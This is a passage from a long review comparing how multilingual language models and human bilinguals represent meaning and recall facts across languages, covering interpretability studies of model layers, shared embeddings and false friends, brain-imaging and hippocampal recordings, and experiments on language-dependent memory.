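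Some of the evidence doesn't fit the four steps neatly. Fierro and colleagues located the first step by adding random noise to the subject's name and then restoring parts of the original computation. In EuroLLM, restoring the early MLPs at the end of the name helped a lot in recovering the right answer, but in XGLM it did not. Turkish and Korean were exceptions in one of the swapping experiments that separate the relation from the language. In mT5, which has a different design, the relation and the language reached the last token at about the same time.

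### When the language is settled

A more recent swapping experiment seems at first to give a different order. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the last token's state from the good translation into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they used a state from the good translation of an unrelated sentence. If the unrelated state has the same effect, the effect cannot depend on the sentence's meaning.

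In Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google, states from translations into English began to switch the output to English at around layer 16. States from unrelated sentences did so equally well. Whether the state came from the same sentence mattered only from layer 17. A reading-comprehension test with four possible answers gave the same result. Qian and Scherrer took questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another, and copied the state from the successful run into the failing one. Accuracy was 22 per cent when they copied the state at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. With states from unrelated questions, accuracy never rose much above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

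They found the same order in two other models. The numbers are the layers at which each effect began:

| Model | Layers in total | Switch to English | Content | Choice between two similar languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column has the weakest support. It comes from pairs such as Norwegian and Swedish, and the swap produced the intended language in at most 12 per cent of those cases in Gemma. Llama switched to English gradually, so its first two stages are harder to tell apart.

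In Qian and Scherrer's account, the model defaults to English, then determines the content, and then the final language. This may be compatible with the order Fierro and colleagues found. Fierro and colleagues always copied the state from an English prompt, so they measured when English reaches the last token, and in both studies that happens just before the answer or the content. Qian and Scherrer add that other languages may take effect later. For Marsh's birthplace, the choice of Turkish could still be unsettled at a layer where the choice of English would already be settled. Neither study tested this on facts in Turkish.

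### Is English a model's first language?

Most multilingual models train on many languages mixed together from the start, so they have no first language in the sense of one learned before the others. They may have a dominant language, and Heredia's work with Spanish–English bilinguals suggests that dominance matters more than the order of learning in people too. Baichuan-2's lean towards Chinese fits this idea.

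The lean also depends on how researchers measure it. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same hidden states. These included the logit lens and the *tuned lens*, which first applies a learned correction to make an early state resemble a final one. They also included a geometric method that groups the hidden states for each language and finds which group a new state most resembles.

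On questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods did. For Llama-3.1, it still strongly favored English in layers where the geometric method already favored the language of the question. The researchers had intermediate versions of two models, and for these the logit lens and the geometric method seldom agreed on the main language at any point in training.

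The lean toward English may still be real, because the other methods have biases of their own. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so when the answer is in Turkish, it may hide any English in earlier layers. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The geometric method learns from states labeled with the language of the input, so it may favor that language. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no correct answer to check any of these methods against.

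The training mix affects the results even when the method stays the same. In translation tasks that did not involve English, English words kept a high probability in the intermediate layers of Llama-2, a lower one in Aya-23, and a still lower one in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens and found a similar contrast. Qwen-3 shifted to English in earlier layers than CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese and whose most likely tokens were mostly Japanese from the early layers on. The study describes such evidence as suggestive rather than causal.

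Similarity to English also does not necessarily mean that English is at the center of a model's processing. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that languages with plenty of training text had hidden states more like those for English, and takes this as a sign of an English-centered pathway. The same pattern could also arise if every language moved towards a common representation as the model learned it better. The best-learned languages would then resemble one another as well as English.

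The dominance of L1 in human bilinguals is a loose parallel to the role of English in the model. In the Revised Hierarchical Model, a learner's L2 words reach their meanings mainly through L1 words. The logit lens shows that a model's intermediate states lie near English words, not that the model needs those words to reach a meaning. The brain evidence that people reading in their L2 activate the L1 translation is a closer match, because that translation may also be a by-product of the meaning rather than a route to it.

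When Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B about fictitious authors, facts taught in English scored an average of 12.5 out of 100 in the four other languages, and facts taught in German scored 12.75. If English were the model's main way into its knowledge, the facts taught in English should have been easier to reach from other languages. English may still have an advantage for facts learned in the original training, which this experiment did not test.

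### Shared spellings

The outer layers fit the comparison less well. A token enters a model as a fixed list of numbers called its *embedding*. Multilingual models normally have one vocabulary for all their languages, so a token spelled the same in two languages has the same embedding in both, even if its meaning differs. *Winter* is a cognate in Dutch and English, but *brand* is a false friend because it means "fire" in Dutch. Bilinguals generally read cognates faster than comparable words, but they read false friends more slowly or at about the same speed.

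Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained four small models on about 400 million tokens, three-quarters of them Dutch and the rest English. The models differed only in which spellings shared an embedding across the two languages. The researchers then gave them sentences from two experiments with Dutch–English bilinguals and measured each word's *surprisal*, which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability. People tend to read words with low surprisal faster. The table shows which words were easier than the control words:

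| Spellings that share an embedding | Cognates easier? | False friends easier? |
|---|---|---|
| All identical spellings | Yes | Yes |
| Cognates and loanwords only | Yes | No |
| False friends only | No | Yes |
| Only names and punctuation | No | No |
| *Human readers* | *Yes* | *No* |

Only the model with shared embeddings for cognates and separate ones for false friends matched the human readers. This arrangement is broadly what BIA+ assumes, but the researchers built it in by sorting the words into cognates and false friends beforehand. The model with the usual kind of vocabulary, where all identical spellings share an embedding, made false friends easier to predict as well as cognates. This seems to be mainly a frequency effect, since a shared embedding is trained on both languages, which makes the word more predictable even if its two meanings are unrelated.

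The comparison uses limited human data, with only 22 sentence pairs for cognates and 32 for false friends, and the false-friend experiment found no significant effect in people. Still, the study shows that a model can reproduce a well-known bilingual effect for a reason that has little to do with meaning.

Larger models can also mistake similar spelling for shared meaning. In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025) asked five open models released between 2022 and 2024 whether an English word and a Spanish, French or German word meant the same thing. Llama-3 answered correctly for 95 per cent of cognates and 25 per cent of false friends; guessing would give 50 per cent. For false friends with identical spelling, such as *gift*, which means "poison" in German, its accuracy was between 0 and 3 per cent.

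The question in the first task may be part of the problem, since a model shown the same word twice can easily treat it as one word. When Tanwar and colleagues gave the models a single word, named its language and offered two meanings, the models were about as accurate on false friends as on cognates. They may well have had both meanings available in the first task and failed to use them.

Bilingual models are better at predicting how a person's first language affects reading beyond the single word. In *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (2026), Issam, Winther and Frank trained small models, each on English and one of 11 other languages, and used them to predict the eye movements of people reading English. Models trained on the reader's first language generally predicted reading times better than models trained on a different one. This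 advantage did not appear in the first glance at a word. It was clearest in measures that include rereading, which probably reflect how people fit a word into the sentence, and it was largest for readers with intermediate English.

The comparison with separate word stores is weakest at the input, because a language model has a single table of embeddings and two languages share an entry whenever they share a token. Brysbaert and Duyck argued that people do not have separate lexicons either, but BIA+ can still have a separate entry for each meaning of *brand*. An ordinary language model has to infer the meaning from the surrounding words.

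### Concepts without perception

Wu and colleagues' "semantic hub" draws on a theory that a region near the front of the brain's temporal lobe combines what people know from sight, hearing and other sources. The concept of a book, for example, combines how books look, how they feel and what people do with them. The theory was not originally about languages, but a child who hears *kitap* at home and *book* at school can connect both words to the same object without anyone translating.

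A model trained only on text has no physical book to connect *kitap* and *book*. It has to link the words through translations, through names and numbers that appear in both languages, or through similar patterns of surrounding words, as Liu and colleagues propose. The strength of the link should therefore depend on the text available. If one of the languages has little training text, a model could poorly connect a concrete noun that any bilingual child knows, because the child gets much of the missing evidence from the physical world.

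Some models also learn from images, which narrows the difference. Wu and colleagues gave pictures of a single color to LLaVA, a model that processes images and text. In some intermediate layers, the word in the whole vocabulary closest to the hidden state was the name of that color more than 20 per cent of the time. But developers usually build such models by adding images to a model already trained on text. Children learn in roughly the opposite order, seeing and handling things before they have words for them.

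Perception matters less directly for facts like Marsh's birthplace. A bilingual who reads in a Turkish magazine that Marsh was born in Vienna gets the fact from text, as a model does. But perception has given this reader concepts of people, cities and births that do not depend on either language, so the reader can store the fact in those terms.

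## Shared geometry without shared units

A bilingual's idea of a dog could be the same in both languages in two ways. The same neurons might respond in the same way to English *dog* and Spanish *perro*. Or the two words might produce quite different patterns of activity, but the pattern for *perro* would be as close to the one for *gato* ("cat") as the pattern for *dog* is to the one for *cat*. The second arrangement is a *shared geometry*, and it has very different consequences for changing what a person or a model knows.

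### Three meanings and two neurons

A pattern of activity is a list of numbers, one for each neuron in a brain or each entry in a model's hidden state. Two languages share a geometry if every pair of meanings is equally far apart in both:

distance(*cat*, *dog*) = distance(*gato*, *perro*), and so on for every other pair

Real distances never match exactly, so researchers measure them for many pairs of words and check how well the two sets correlate.

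Under this definition, a single neuron can behave quite differently in the two languages. In this made-up example, two neurons respond to three words in English and their translations in Spanish:

| Meaning | English: neuron A | English: neuron B | Spanish: neuron A | Spanish: neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat / *gato* | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| dog / *perro* | 13 | 14 | 24 | 17 |
| earth / *tierra* | 19 | 22 | 32 | 11 |

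Neuron A's activity rises by 3 from *cat* to *dog* and neuron B's rises by 4, so the distance between the two words is 5 by Pythagoras's theorem. The distance from *gato* to *perro* is also 5, because A rises by 4 and B falls by 3. Both languages also have a distance of 10 between the words for dog and earth, and 15 between those for cat and earth. Yet among the three words in each language, neuron B is most active for *earth* in English and least active for *tierra* in Spanish.

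The three English words lie on a straight line, and so do the three Spanish ones, but the lines are at right angles. Other neurons could recover a word's meaning from its position along the line for its language, which is that language's *readout axis*:

English position = 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B

Spanish position = 0.8 × A − 0.6 × B

In English, *cat* is at 14 and *dog* at 19. In Spanish, *gato* is at 4 and *perro* at 9. Suppose something adds 3 to neuron A and 4 to neuron B whenever the person hears either word for a cat. The English position of *cat* rises from 14 to 19, so the word now means "dog". The activity for *gato* also rises, from 20 to 23 in neuron A and from 20 to 24 in neuron B, but its Spanish position is still 4. The change therefore alters only the English meaning, even though both languages use both neurons.

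In general, the change in Spanish is the change in English multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the axes, so none of it carries over at 90 degrees and half does at 60. If the Spanish patterns were the English ones with every word shifted by the same amount and no rotation, the whole change would carry over, and *gato* would also turn into "dog".

### Decoding words across languages

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. In a decoding experiment, researchers train a program to identify words in one language from their voxel patterns, then test it on the patterns produced by the words' translations. If it does better than guessing, the patterns for words and their translations must have something in common.

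For *Brain-based translation* (2014), João Correia and colleagues had Dutch–English bilinguals listen to words for animals in both languages and judge whether each word named a living thing. A program could identify the words across languages from brain activity in several regions, including the left anterior temporal lobe, which the "hub" theory of concepts emphasizes. The program had to tell one animal from another, so detecting a general difference between animals and objects would not have been enough.

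Van de Putte, De Baene and colleagues (2018), in *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations*, asked whether the overlap also extends across tasks. They had 22 Dutch–French bilinguals name pictures, read words and listen to words for the same ten concepts. The translations didn't resemble each other, such as *paard* and *cheval* ("horse"), and each participant named one picture of a horse in Dutch and a very different one in French. For each task, there were at least some brain regions where the program beat the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

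The regions differed from task to task, however. For naming they were mainly visual areas and parts of the temporal lobe, and for listening mainly areas involved in movement. In the listening task, the program may have detected button presses rather than meaning, because participants pressed one button for things bigger than a football and another for smaller things, and the buttons were the same in both languages. When Van de Putte and colleagues trained the program on one task in one language and tested it on a different task in the other, it succeeded in only one region, the left lingual gyrus, and only between naming and reading. This is weak support for a single store that serves every language and every task, though the method may have been too insensitive to detect one.

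Decoding also cannot show whether two languages use the same neurons. The voxels in this study were cubes 3 millimeters wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. If Dutch and French used separate neurons that lay side by side in the same voxels, the program could succeed just as well.

### The same stories in Chinese and English

Ten nouns are a small part of a language. Chen (2024), in *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System*, reports an early version of a study that appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2026 and used whole stories. Six native Chinese speakers who were fluent in English read autobiographical stories in the scanner, one word at a time, for more than two hours in each language. Chen represented the meaning of each word as a list of 300 numbers, then fitted a model for each voxel in each language:

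voxel's activity ≈ (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + …

The weights show which meanings make a voxel more active. Chen sorted the voxels' weights into five groups: family, communication, thinking, places, and numbers and names. On a map averaged across participants, 81 per cent of the well-predicted locations belonged to the same group in both languages. Weights fitted to responses to English also predicted responses to Chinese, and vice versa.

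Within these broad groups, the weights shifted between languages. For example, one voxel responded to places in both languages, but leaned toward number words such as *four* in English and words such as *moving* in Chinese. Voxels for family, communication and thinking shifted the other way, toward number words in Chinese and toward actions and relationships in English. The shifts were largely consistent across participants, so they are unlikely to be noise. They could be an artifact if the lists of numbers representing English and Chinese words did not line up properly, but Chen found similar shifts with lists from mBERT, a multilingual language model.

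Chen concludes that bilinguals share meanings across languages and that each language modulates them. This fits de Groot's idea that translations overlap in part. De Groot also expected concrete words to overlap more than abstract ones, but Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2025), in *Cortical representations are similar across English and Chinese*, analyzed six Chinese–English readers and found high similarity between the languages for both kinds of words. The similarity was greatest in voxels that responded strongly to either concrete or abstract meanings.

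Chen's method has much the same limits as decoding. Each voxel contains a great many neurons, and the scanner took about two seconds to record each image, long enough for a participant to read several words. A voxel could have the same weights in both languages even if few of its neurons responded the same way to both.

### Neurons in the hippocampus

Electrodes can record individual neurons, but researchers can use them in people only when there is a medical reason to implant them. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes a study, published in *Cell*, of four patients with severe epilepsy. All four had learned English and Spanish by about age five and used both every day. Yan and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, while the patients listened to matching stories and podcasts in the two languages. Two of the patients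 also read phrases aloud and held conversations (Dolan, 2026, *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages*).

A few neurons in every hundred responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as *earth* and *tierra*. Most neurons responded most strongly to one set of meanings in English and a largely unrelated set in Spanish. Even so, when two words produced similar patterns of activity across the neurons in English, their translations also produced similar patterns in Spanish. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports that this remained true when the researchers excluded the few matching neurons.

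Nearly the same neurons contributed to both sets of patterns, in nearly the same amounts, but the readout axes differed, as they do for neurons A and B in the example. The researchers could predict the response to a Spanish word they had held back by rotating the English patterns. Yan suggests that the rotation keeps the two languages from interfering, so that a person who hears *gato* does not blurt out *cat*. In the example, the same rotation kept a change to *cat* from affecting *gato*.

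Four people and two related languages are not much to generalize from, and hundreds of neurons are a tiny sample of the hippocampus. One patient was also under general anesthesia, after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe. Dolan reports that this patient's data largely matched the others', which is reassuring about the result. It also shows that the brain can represent a story the person cannot access, since someone under anesthesia cannot answer questions about it.

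Sameer Sheth, one of the senior researchers, says in Baylor's account that the brain "may store meaning in a language-independent format". The recordings cannot establish this because the study neither examined nor changed the connections between neurons.

### Shifted words in a translation model

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, looked for a shared geometry in a version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for translating among 200 languages. Mathewson took 101 basic concepts, such as water and night, in 135 languages, and recorded the hidden states from the model's encoder, the part that processes the text to be translated. Each state was then divided into four parts:

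state = overall average + concept + language + remainder

The concept part is the same for a word and all its translations. The language part is the same for every word in a language, so it is a shift rather than a rotation. The table shows how much of the variation between states each part accounts for, in per cent:

| Input | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 44.7 | 25.7 | 29.6 |
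| The word inside an English sentence | 64.4 | 3.8 | 31.8 |

For words alone, different concepts were on average only 1.15 times as far apart as translations of the same concept. This ratio rose to 2.46 after Mathewson subtracted the language part, and it was 1.01 when the concepts were randomly shuffled. So the model has a common arrangement of meanings across languages, but a shift for each language hides much of it.

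Mathewson compares these results with several human findings. Languages with plenty of training text are closer to the common arrangement, which Mathewson likens to the Revised Hierarchical Model's claim that words and meanings are more strongly linked in a person's better language. The comparison is reasonable, but distances between states cannot test the Revised Hierarchical Model's claims about routes through the L1, and NLLB-200 might simply represent a language less accurately when it was trained on less text in it.

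The comparison with BIA+ is looser. Mathewson likens NLLB-200's single encoder to the single lexicon in BIA+, and the marker that sets the output language to the decision stage. But NLLB-200 also receives a marker for the input language, whereas in BIA+ the words activate the language nodes. Some of the shift Mathewson measured may come from the input-language marker rather than from the words.

Chen's results are the closest match. The concept part resembles the meanings that Chen's readers shared, and the remainder resembles the finer shifts between languages. Related words such as *man* and *woman* tended to deviate in similar ways within a language, so the remainder is not just noise. However, Mathewson examined one small model that had learned only from translations. Training rewards such a model for treating translations alike, so a shared arrangement is less surprising in it than in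 a bilingual person or in a language model that learns mainly by predicting the next word.

It is also unclear whether languages in models differ mainly by a shift or by a rotation. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, the preprint of the *Cell* study, reports separate readout axes in both mBERT and the hippocampus. This could be consistent with Mathewson's finding, since any effects of a rotation would fall within the nearly one-third of the variation that Mathewson's formula doesn't explain. Wu and colleagues steered Spanish and Chinese text with English words, so at least some directions in a language model must work across languages.

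### Why matching representations do not mean one stored fact

These findings make it tempting to argue as follows:

1. A model represents the same thing in matching ways in different languages.
2. If the representations match, the model has stored each fact once.
3. One change to the weights will therefore correct a fact in every language.

The first premise is roughly right for common words but less so for others. Mathewson's concepts scored from 0.91 for *night* to 0.12 for *louse*, where 1 means that the states for all the translations point in the same direction. None of the studies in this section measured representations of facts such as Elena Marsh's birthplace.

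The second premise does not follow from the first, because representations can match without common storage. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of native speakers of English, Chinese and French as they listened to the same story. A program that had learned to predict brain activity in speakers of one language could also predict it in speakers of the others. Language models trained on entirely different languages also had similar representations, especially in their middle layers. Yet the speakers share no neurons and the models share no weights. If an English speaker learns that Marsh was born in Graz, not Vienna, a French speaker will still believe it was Vienna.

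The same thing can happen inside one model. Suppose an MLP has two key–value pairs for Marsh's birthplace. The Turkish question matches the first key and the English question matches the second, but both values represent Vienna. The hidden states after this layer will look much alike in both languages. If someone changes the first value to Graz, the model will answer "Graz" in Turkish and "Vienna" in English. A researcher who compared only the original states could not have known there were two copies.

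A better argument is that a model processes every language with the same weights, whereas people have separate brains. If the Turkish and English questions produced identical hidden states at some layer, any change to the weights after that layer would affect both answers equally. But the states cannot stay identical all the way through, because the model has to answer one question in Turkish and the other in English.

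If someone changes a value using the Turkish question, the change affects the English answer only as much as the English state matches the same key. A rotation or shift between the two languages' states can weaken that match while preserving every distance between meanings. How far a change carries over therefore depends on how the states differ, which a general measure of similarity does not capture. Verma and colleagues found a mismatch between edits of the same facts in different languages.

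Different responses to two languages also don't show that each language has its own neurons. Neurons A and B respond differently in English and Spanish, but both are used in both languages, so damage to either neuron could affect both languages. Some people lose one language after a brain injury and keep the other. A shared geometry neither predicts this nor rules it out.

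## Facts people recall better in the language of learning

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke could easily tell American friends her summer address in France, but had trouble giving them her telephone number there. As Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) recount in *Language and number*, she had to say the number in French, picture the digits and then read them off in English.

This is an example of *language-dependent memory*, which is better recall when the language of the question matches the language of learning. When the languages differ, a person may recall the fact slowly, as Spelke did with the number in English, or may give a wrong answer or none at all. Slow recall and failed recall should be treated separately because the language models taught about invented authors mostly failed to recall what they had learned.

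Language-dependent memory is also different from weakness in one language. In a made-up example, native speakers of Turkish with moderate English learn some facts in each language, then answer questions in both. The table shows the percentage they get right:

| Learned in | Asked in Turkish | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 90 | 60 |
| English | 80 | 70 |

These bilinguals recall more in Turkish, whichever language they learned the facts in, because their Turkish is better. But in each language they also score 10 points higher on facts they learned in that language, and only this advantage is language-dependent memory. An experimenter who taught every fact in Turkish would find scores 30 points lower in English than in Turkish, and could not tell that 20 of those points came from weaker English.

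### Memories of life events

*Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories* (Marian and Neisser, 2000) reports two experiments on the life memories of Russian–English bilinguals. *Language-Dependent Memory* (Marian, 1999) gives detailed figures for what appear to be the same experiments.

The first involved 20 students at Cornell University who had moved to the United States at an average age of 14. Each had one interview entirely in Russian and one entirely in English. In each interview, the experimenter gave them eight words, such as *summer* or *doctor*, and asked for the first event from their own lives that came to mind. The students believed that the study was about storytelling. Afterwards they said which language people had been speaking at the time of each event. The table shows the average number of memories per interview:

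| Language spoken at the time | Interview in Russian | Interview in English |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 5.15 | 2.85 |
| English | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| A mixture | 1.45 | 1.75 |

Each column adds up to almost eight, so nearly every word brought back a memory in either language. The language of the interview changed which memory came to mind first. This doesn't count as slower or failed recall, because nobody asked the students for a particular event.

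In the second experiment, with 24 students, half the words in each interview were in the other language, but the students always replied in the language of the interview. There were 96 words for each combination, and this is how many of them brought back an event from a time when people were speaking English:

| | Russian word | English word |
|---|---|---|
| Interview in Russian | 10 | 17 |
| Interview in English | 27 | 37 |

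An English word helped, and so did an English interview, which had the larger effect on these memories.

Speaking English may have helped the students recall these events partly by making them think of America, since their English memories came from their lives there. The effect doesn't appear in every group. Marian describes a study by Schrauf and Rubin of older Spanish–English bilinguals, whose memories came from about the age of 40 in both languages. They had been using both languages for almost 40 years, so Marian suggests that their age at an event was no longer a good sign of its language.

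### General knowledge and school lessons

*Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism*, by Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues, reviews later studies of memory for facts. In one of them, Marian and Kaushanskaya asked general-knowledge questions to 20 native Mandarin speakers who had started learning English at about age 11. Each question had one, two or many right answers. For example, people asked to name a statue of someone with a raised arm could choose the Statue of Liberty or a statue of Mao.

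The table gives the effect of matching the language of the question to the language of learning. The measure, η², runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the match accounts for more of the variation between answers:

| Right answers | Example | Effect on the answers given | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Name four lakes | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Two | Name a statue with a raised arm | 0.66 | 0.43 |
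| One | Name the capital of Illinois | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The large effects in the first two rows again mostly reflect which right answer participants chose. When a question had two right answers, they gave the one they had learned in Mandarin 72 per cent of the time when asked in Mandarin and 49 per cent of the time when asked in English. They gave the other right answer the rest of the time, so a lower figure does not mean they had forgotten anything.

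Elena Marsh has only one birthplace, so the last row is the closest to her case. For such questions, whether the language of the question matched the language of learning made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants took longer to answer questions about facts they had learned in Mandarin when the questions were in English (about 5.6 seconds) than when they were in Mandarin (3.7 seconds). This difference was significant when the researchers analyzed these questions alone, but not in a stricter test. It may have come partly from weaker English, because participants showed no similar slowdown when asked in Mandarin about facts they had learned in English.

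Language can also affect how much people recall. Marian and Fausey taught Spanish–English bilinguals material from biology, chemistry, history and mythology. Participants gave more correct answers when they learned and answered in the same language, but only if they were balanced bilinguals, with similar skill in both languages. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that learning and remembering in a weaker language takes so much effort that language becomes a less noticeable cue. In another study they review, which is closer to the Marsh example, Bilgin and colleagues found that highly proficient Turkish–English students remembered invented stories better in the language they had read them in.

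Bilinguals who are stronger in one language also have language-dependent memory. Marian and Kaushanskaya's participants were better at Mandarin than at English, and the effect was about the same size whether the gap in their skills was small or large. But the gaps may not have varied enough to show a difference.

### Exact numbers, estimates and invented history

With general-knowledge questions, researchers also have to work out afterwards where and in what language each person learned the answer. Spelke and Tsivkin avoided this problem by teaching the material themselves. Each of their three experiments involved eight students in the United States who were native Russian speakers and had begun learning English in their teens. The students learned some material in Russian and some in English over several sessions, then answered questions about all of it in both languages. They chose between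 two answers on a screen, with all numbers written out as words.

In the first experiment, the students practiced exact sums, such as 54 plus 48, and unfamiliar sums in base 6 or base 8. They also practiced estimating cube roots and logarithms. When tested, they solved the exact sums faster in the language of training, but were equally fast at the estimates in both languages. The advantage for exact sums appeared after training in English too, even though all the students preferred to do elementary arithmetic in Russian.

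Extra practice at reading certain number words in the language of training does not explain the result. Spelke and Tsivkin tested this by having half the problems use numbers that also appeared in different problems in the other language. When the students switched languages, they were no faster on these problems than on the rest.

In the second experiment, all the students practised the same additions, but four learned the exact answers and four learned to choose the nearest round number. Only those who had learned exact answers were slower in the other language. The difference therefore seems to depend on whether the answer is exact rather than on the kind of calculation. In multiplication, the students did better in the language of training for both exact and approximate answers, but they made so many errors on the approximate problems that their speeds are hard to interpret.

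The students rarely got a sum wrong in either language. In the first experiment, they made errors on only about 1 per cent of the problems asked in the untrained language. This is weak evidence that they had recalled the answers, because they could have added the numbers again.

They could not do that in the third experiment, where each student learned a lesson about the history of Kapnopa, an invented country, in one language and a lesson about an invented traveler in the other. They went through each lesson 18 times. In the history lesson, farmers met in an underground cave almost 430 years ago. Students later answered questions about when the farmers had met (430 or 480 years ago) and where (in a cave or in a house).

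| Kind of fact | Example | Faster in the language of learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Large exact numbers | 430 years ago | Yes |
| Objects | A cave | No |
| Simple fractions and low ordinal numbers | Three-fourths, the second election | Yes |
| Directions | Left, north | Yes |
| Times of day and seasons | Mid-morning, winter | Yes, but slightly less accurate |

The last two rows show that only facts about objects were free of the effect, so Spelke and Tsivkin's summary of their results as a contrast between exact numbers and "non-numerical facts" is too simple. The students' stronger Russian also influenced the results. For fractions, directions and times, they answered faster in Russian overall, and slightly faster in Russian even on facts they had learned in English. When answering in English, they were still faster on facts they had learned in English than on facts they had learned in Russian,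 as in the made-up example.

Accuracy remained high in both languages, so the students must have carried the facts from one to the other. But they only had to choose between two answers. A student who picked *cave* over *house* might not have remembered the cave if asked simply where the farmers met, so the test could have missed some failures of recall.

Spelke and Tsivkin also asked about the names of characters and landmarks, but only as filler, and did not analyze the answers. This limits the comparison with Marsh, because *Vienna* is a name. If people recall names the way they recall objects, a bilingual should recall her birthplace equally fast in both languages, but if they recall names the way they recall numbers or directions, she should be slower in the language in which she did not learn it.

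### Arithmetic and algebra

Spelke and Tsivkin tested 24 students, and other researchers have since replicated their arithmetic results with Chinese–English and German–English bilinguals, according to *Language and the Algebraic Mind*. In that paper, Zhou, Qin and Roberts asked whether the effect extends to algebra. An earlier study by Qin and Opfer had found no effect for algebra, possibly because the algebra was too easy. The participants already knew the rule well, and they took nearly twice as long on the arithmetic as on the algebra.

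Zhou and colleagues therefore invented a rule:

A # B = A × B + A − B

They trained 39 Chinese–English undergraduates to recognize correct uses of the # operation, such as "six # eight = six × eight + six − eight". Each student learned this rule in one language and some multiplication problems in the other. When the multiplication problems were in English, students who had learned them in English took 2.97 seconds on average, while those who had learned them in Chinese took 3.77. Training in Chinese gave no such advantage when the problems were in Chinese, perhaps because students who trained in English had been translating the problems into Chinese during training.

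For algebra, the language of training made no significant difference, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. On algebra questions in Chinese, the two groups' averages differed by about half a second, so a larger study might find an effect. The students could also recognize the right pattern of symbols by eye. A rule that a person can apply to any pair of numbers is also very different from an isolated fact, such as a birthplace or a date.

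Researchers also disagree about whether people can reach arithmetic facts only through the language in which they learned them. In *Early Learning Shapes the Memory Networks for Arithmetic*, Spanish–English bilinguals who had learned arithmetic in only one language judged whether the answers to simple multiplication problems were correct. In the language of learning, their brain responses were larger and more like their responses to digits, even when the other language had become dominant. The study concludes that the memory networks form when people first learn arithmetic and do not depend on which language is dominant later.

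According to Cerda and Wicha's review, *Arithmetic in the Bilingual Brain* (2024), the usual interpretation is that people access arithmetic facts "more efficiently or solely" in the language of learning. The first claim predicts slower recall in the other language, while the second predicts that people will fail unless they translate the problem or work out the answer again. Cerda and Wicha report that recent research points away from a memory restricted to one language, and that experience of using each language also matters. They also warn that children and adults process arithmetic differently, so a child who has just learned the multiplication table may depend on its language more than an adult does.

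### Stored in words or prompted by language

Language-dependent memory has two main explanations. In the first, *verbal storage*, a person remembers a fact in the words of one language. A reader of a Turkish magazine might store something like *Viyana'da doğdu* ("was born in Vienna") and have to translate an English question about Marsh into Turkish to recall it.

The other explanation is that the reader stores the fact once, in a form that does not depend on language, and that Turkish acts as a *retrieval cue*. This explanation applies *encoding specificity*, a principle that Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed in 1973. People store some of the circumstances in which they learn something, and they recall it more easily when similar circumstances return. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues give the example of scuba divers, who remembered word lists they had learned underwater better when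 they were underwater again. A question in Turkish would help the reader in the same way.

Spelke and Tsivkin's third experiment seems to support verbal storage. The students learned about the cave and the 430 years in the same lesson and the same language. If hearing Russian again helped them recall the number, it should have helped them recall the cave too. People might store an exact number in words because they cannot easily picture 430 years as distinct from 480, whereas they can picture a cave without naming it.

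However, the same result could arise if language helps recall only when better cues are missing. A mental picture of farmers in a cave may be enough for someone to recall the answer, so language would add little. Marian and Kaushanskaya's results fit this idea, since language mattered most when a question had several right answers and least when it had only one.

Marian's second experiment supports the cue explanation more directly. An English word brought back an English memory 17 times out of 96 in a Russian interview and 37 times in an English one. The language of the word cannot explain the difference, because it was English both times. But the students also had to tell the story in the language of the interview. If they had stored some memories in English words, they may have avoided telling those in Russian because they would have had to translate.

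Each explanation may be right about some memories. *Internal languages of retrieval (2000)* distinguishes life memories that come to bilinguals in the words of a particular language from those that consist of images or concepts. A memory's type appears to be stable over time. Spelke and Tsivkin also raise the possibility that their students stored the same number both in words and in a form independent of language, and could retrieve the words faster.

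A better test would make facts about objects as hard to recall as facts about numbers. Students could learn about farmers in ten invented countries who meet in ten similar places, so that they couldn't identify the answer from a mental picture alone. If language is a general cue, it should affect recall of the meeting places too. If the effect comes from storing numbers in words, it should be limited to numbers and other facts that people remember verbally. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

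Under both explanations, a fluent bilingual who has learned Marsh's birthplace well in Turkish should usually be able to give it in English. The person can translate the fact if it is stored in Turkish words, and if Turkish is only a cue, Marsh's name may be enough to recall it. The person is more likely to fail after reading about her only once, or when recalling a whole story rather than one fact.

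## Facts models recall only in the language of learning

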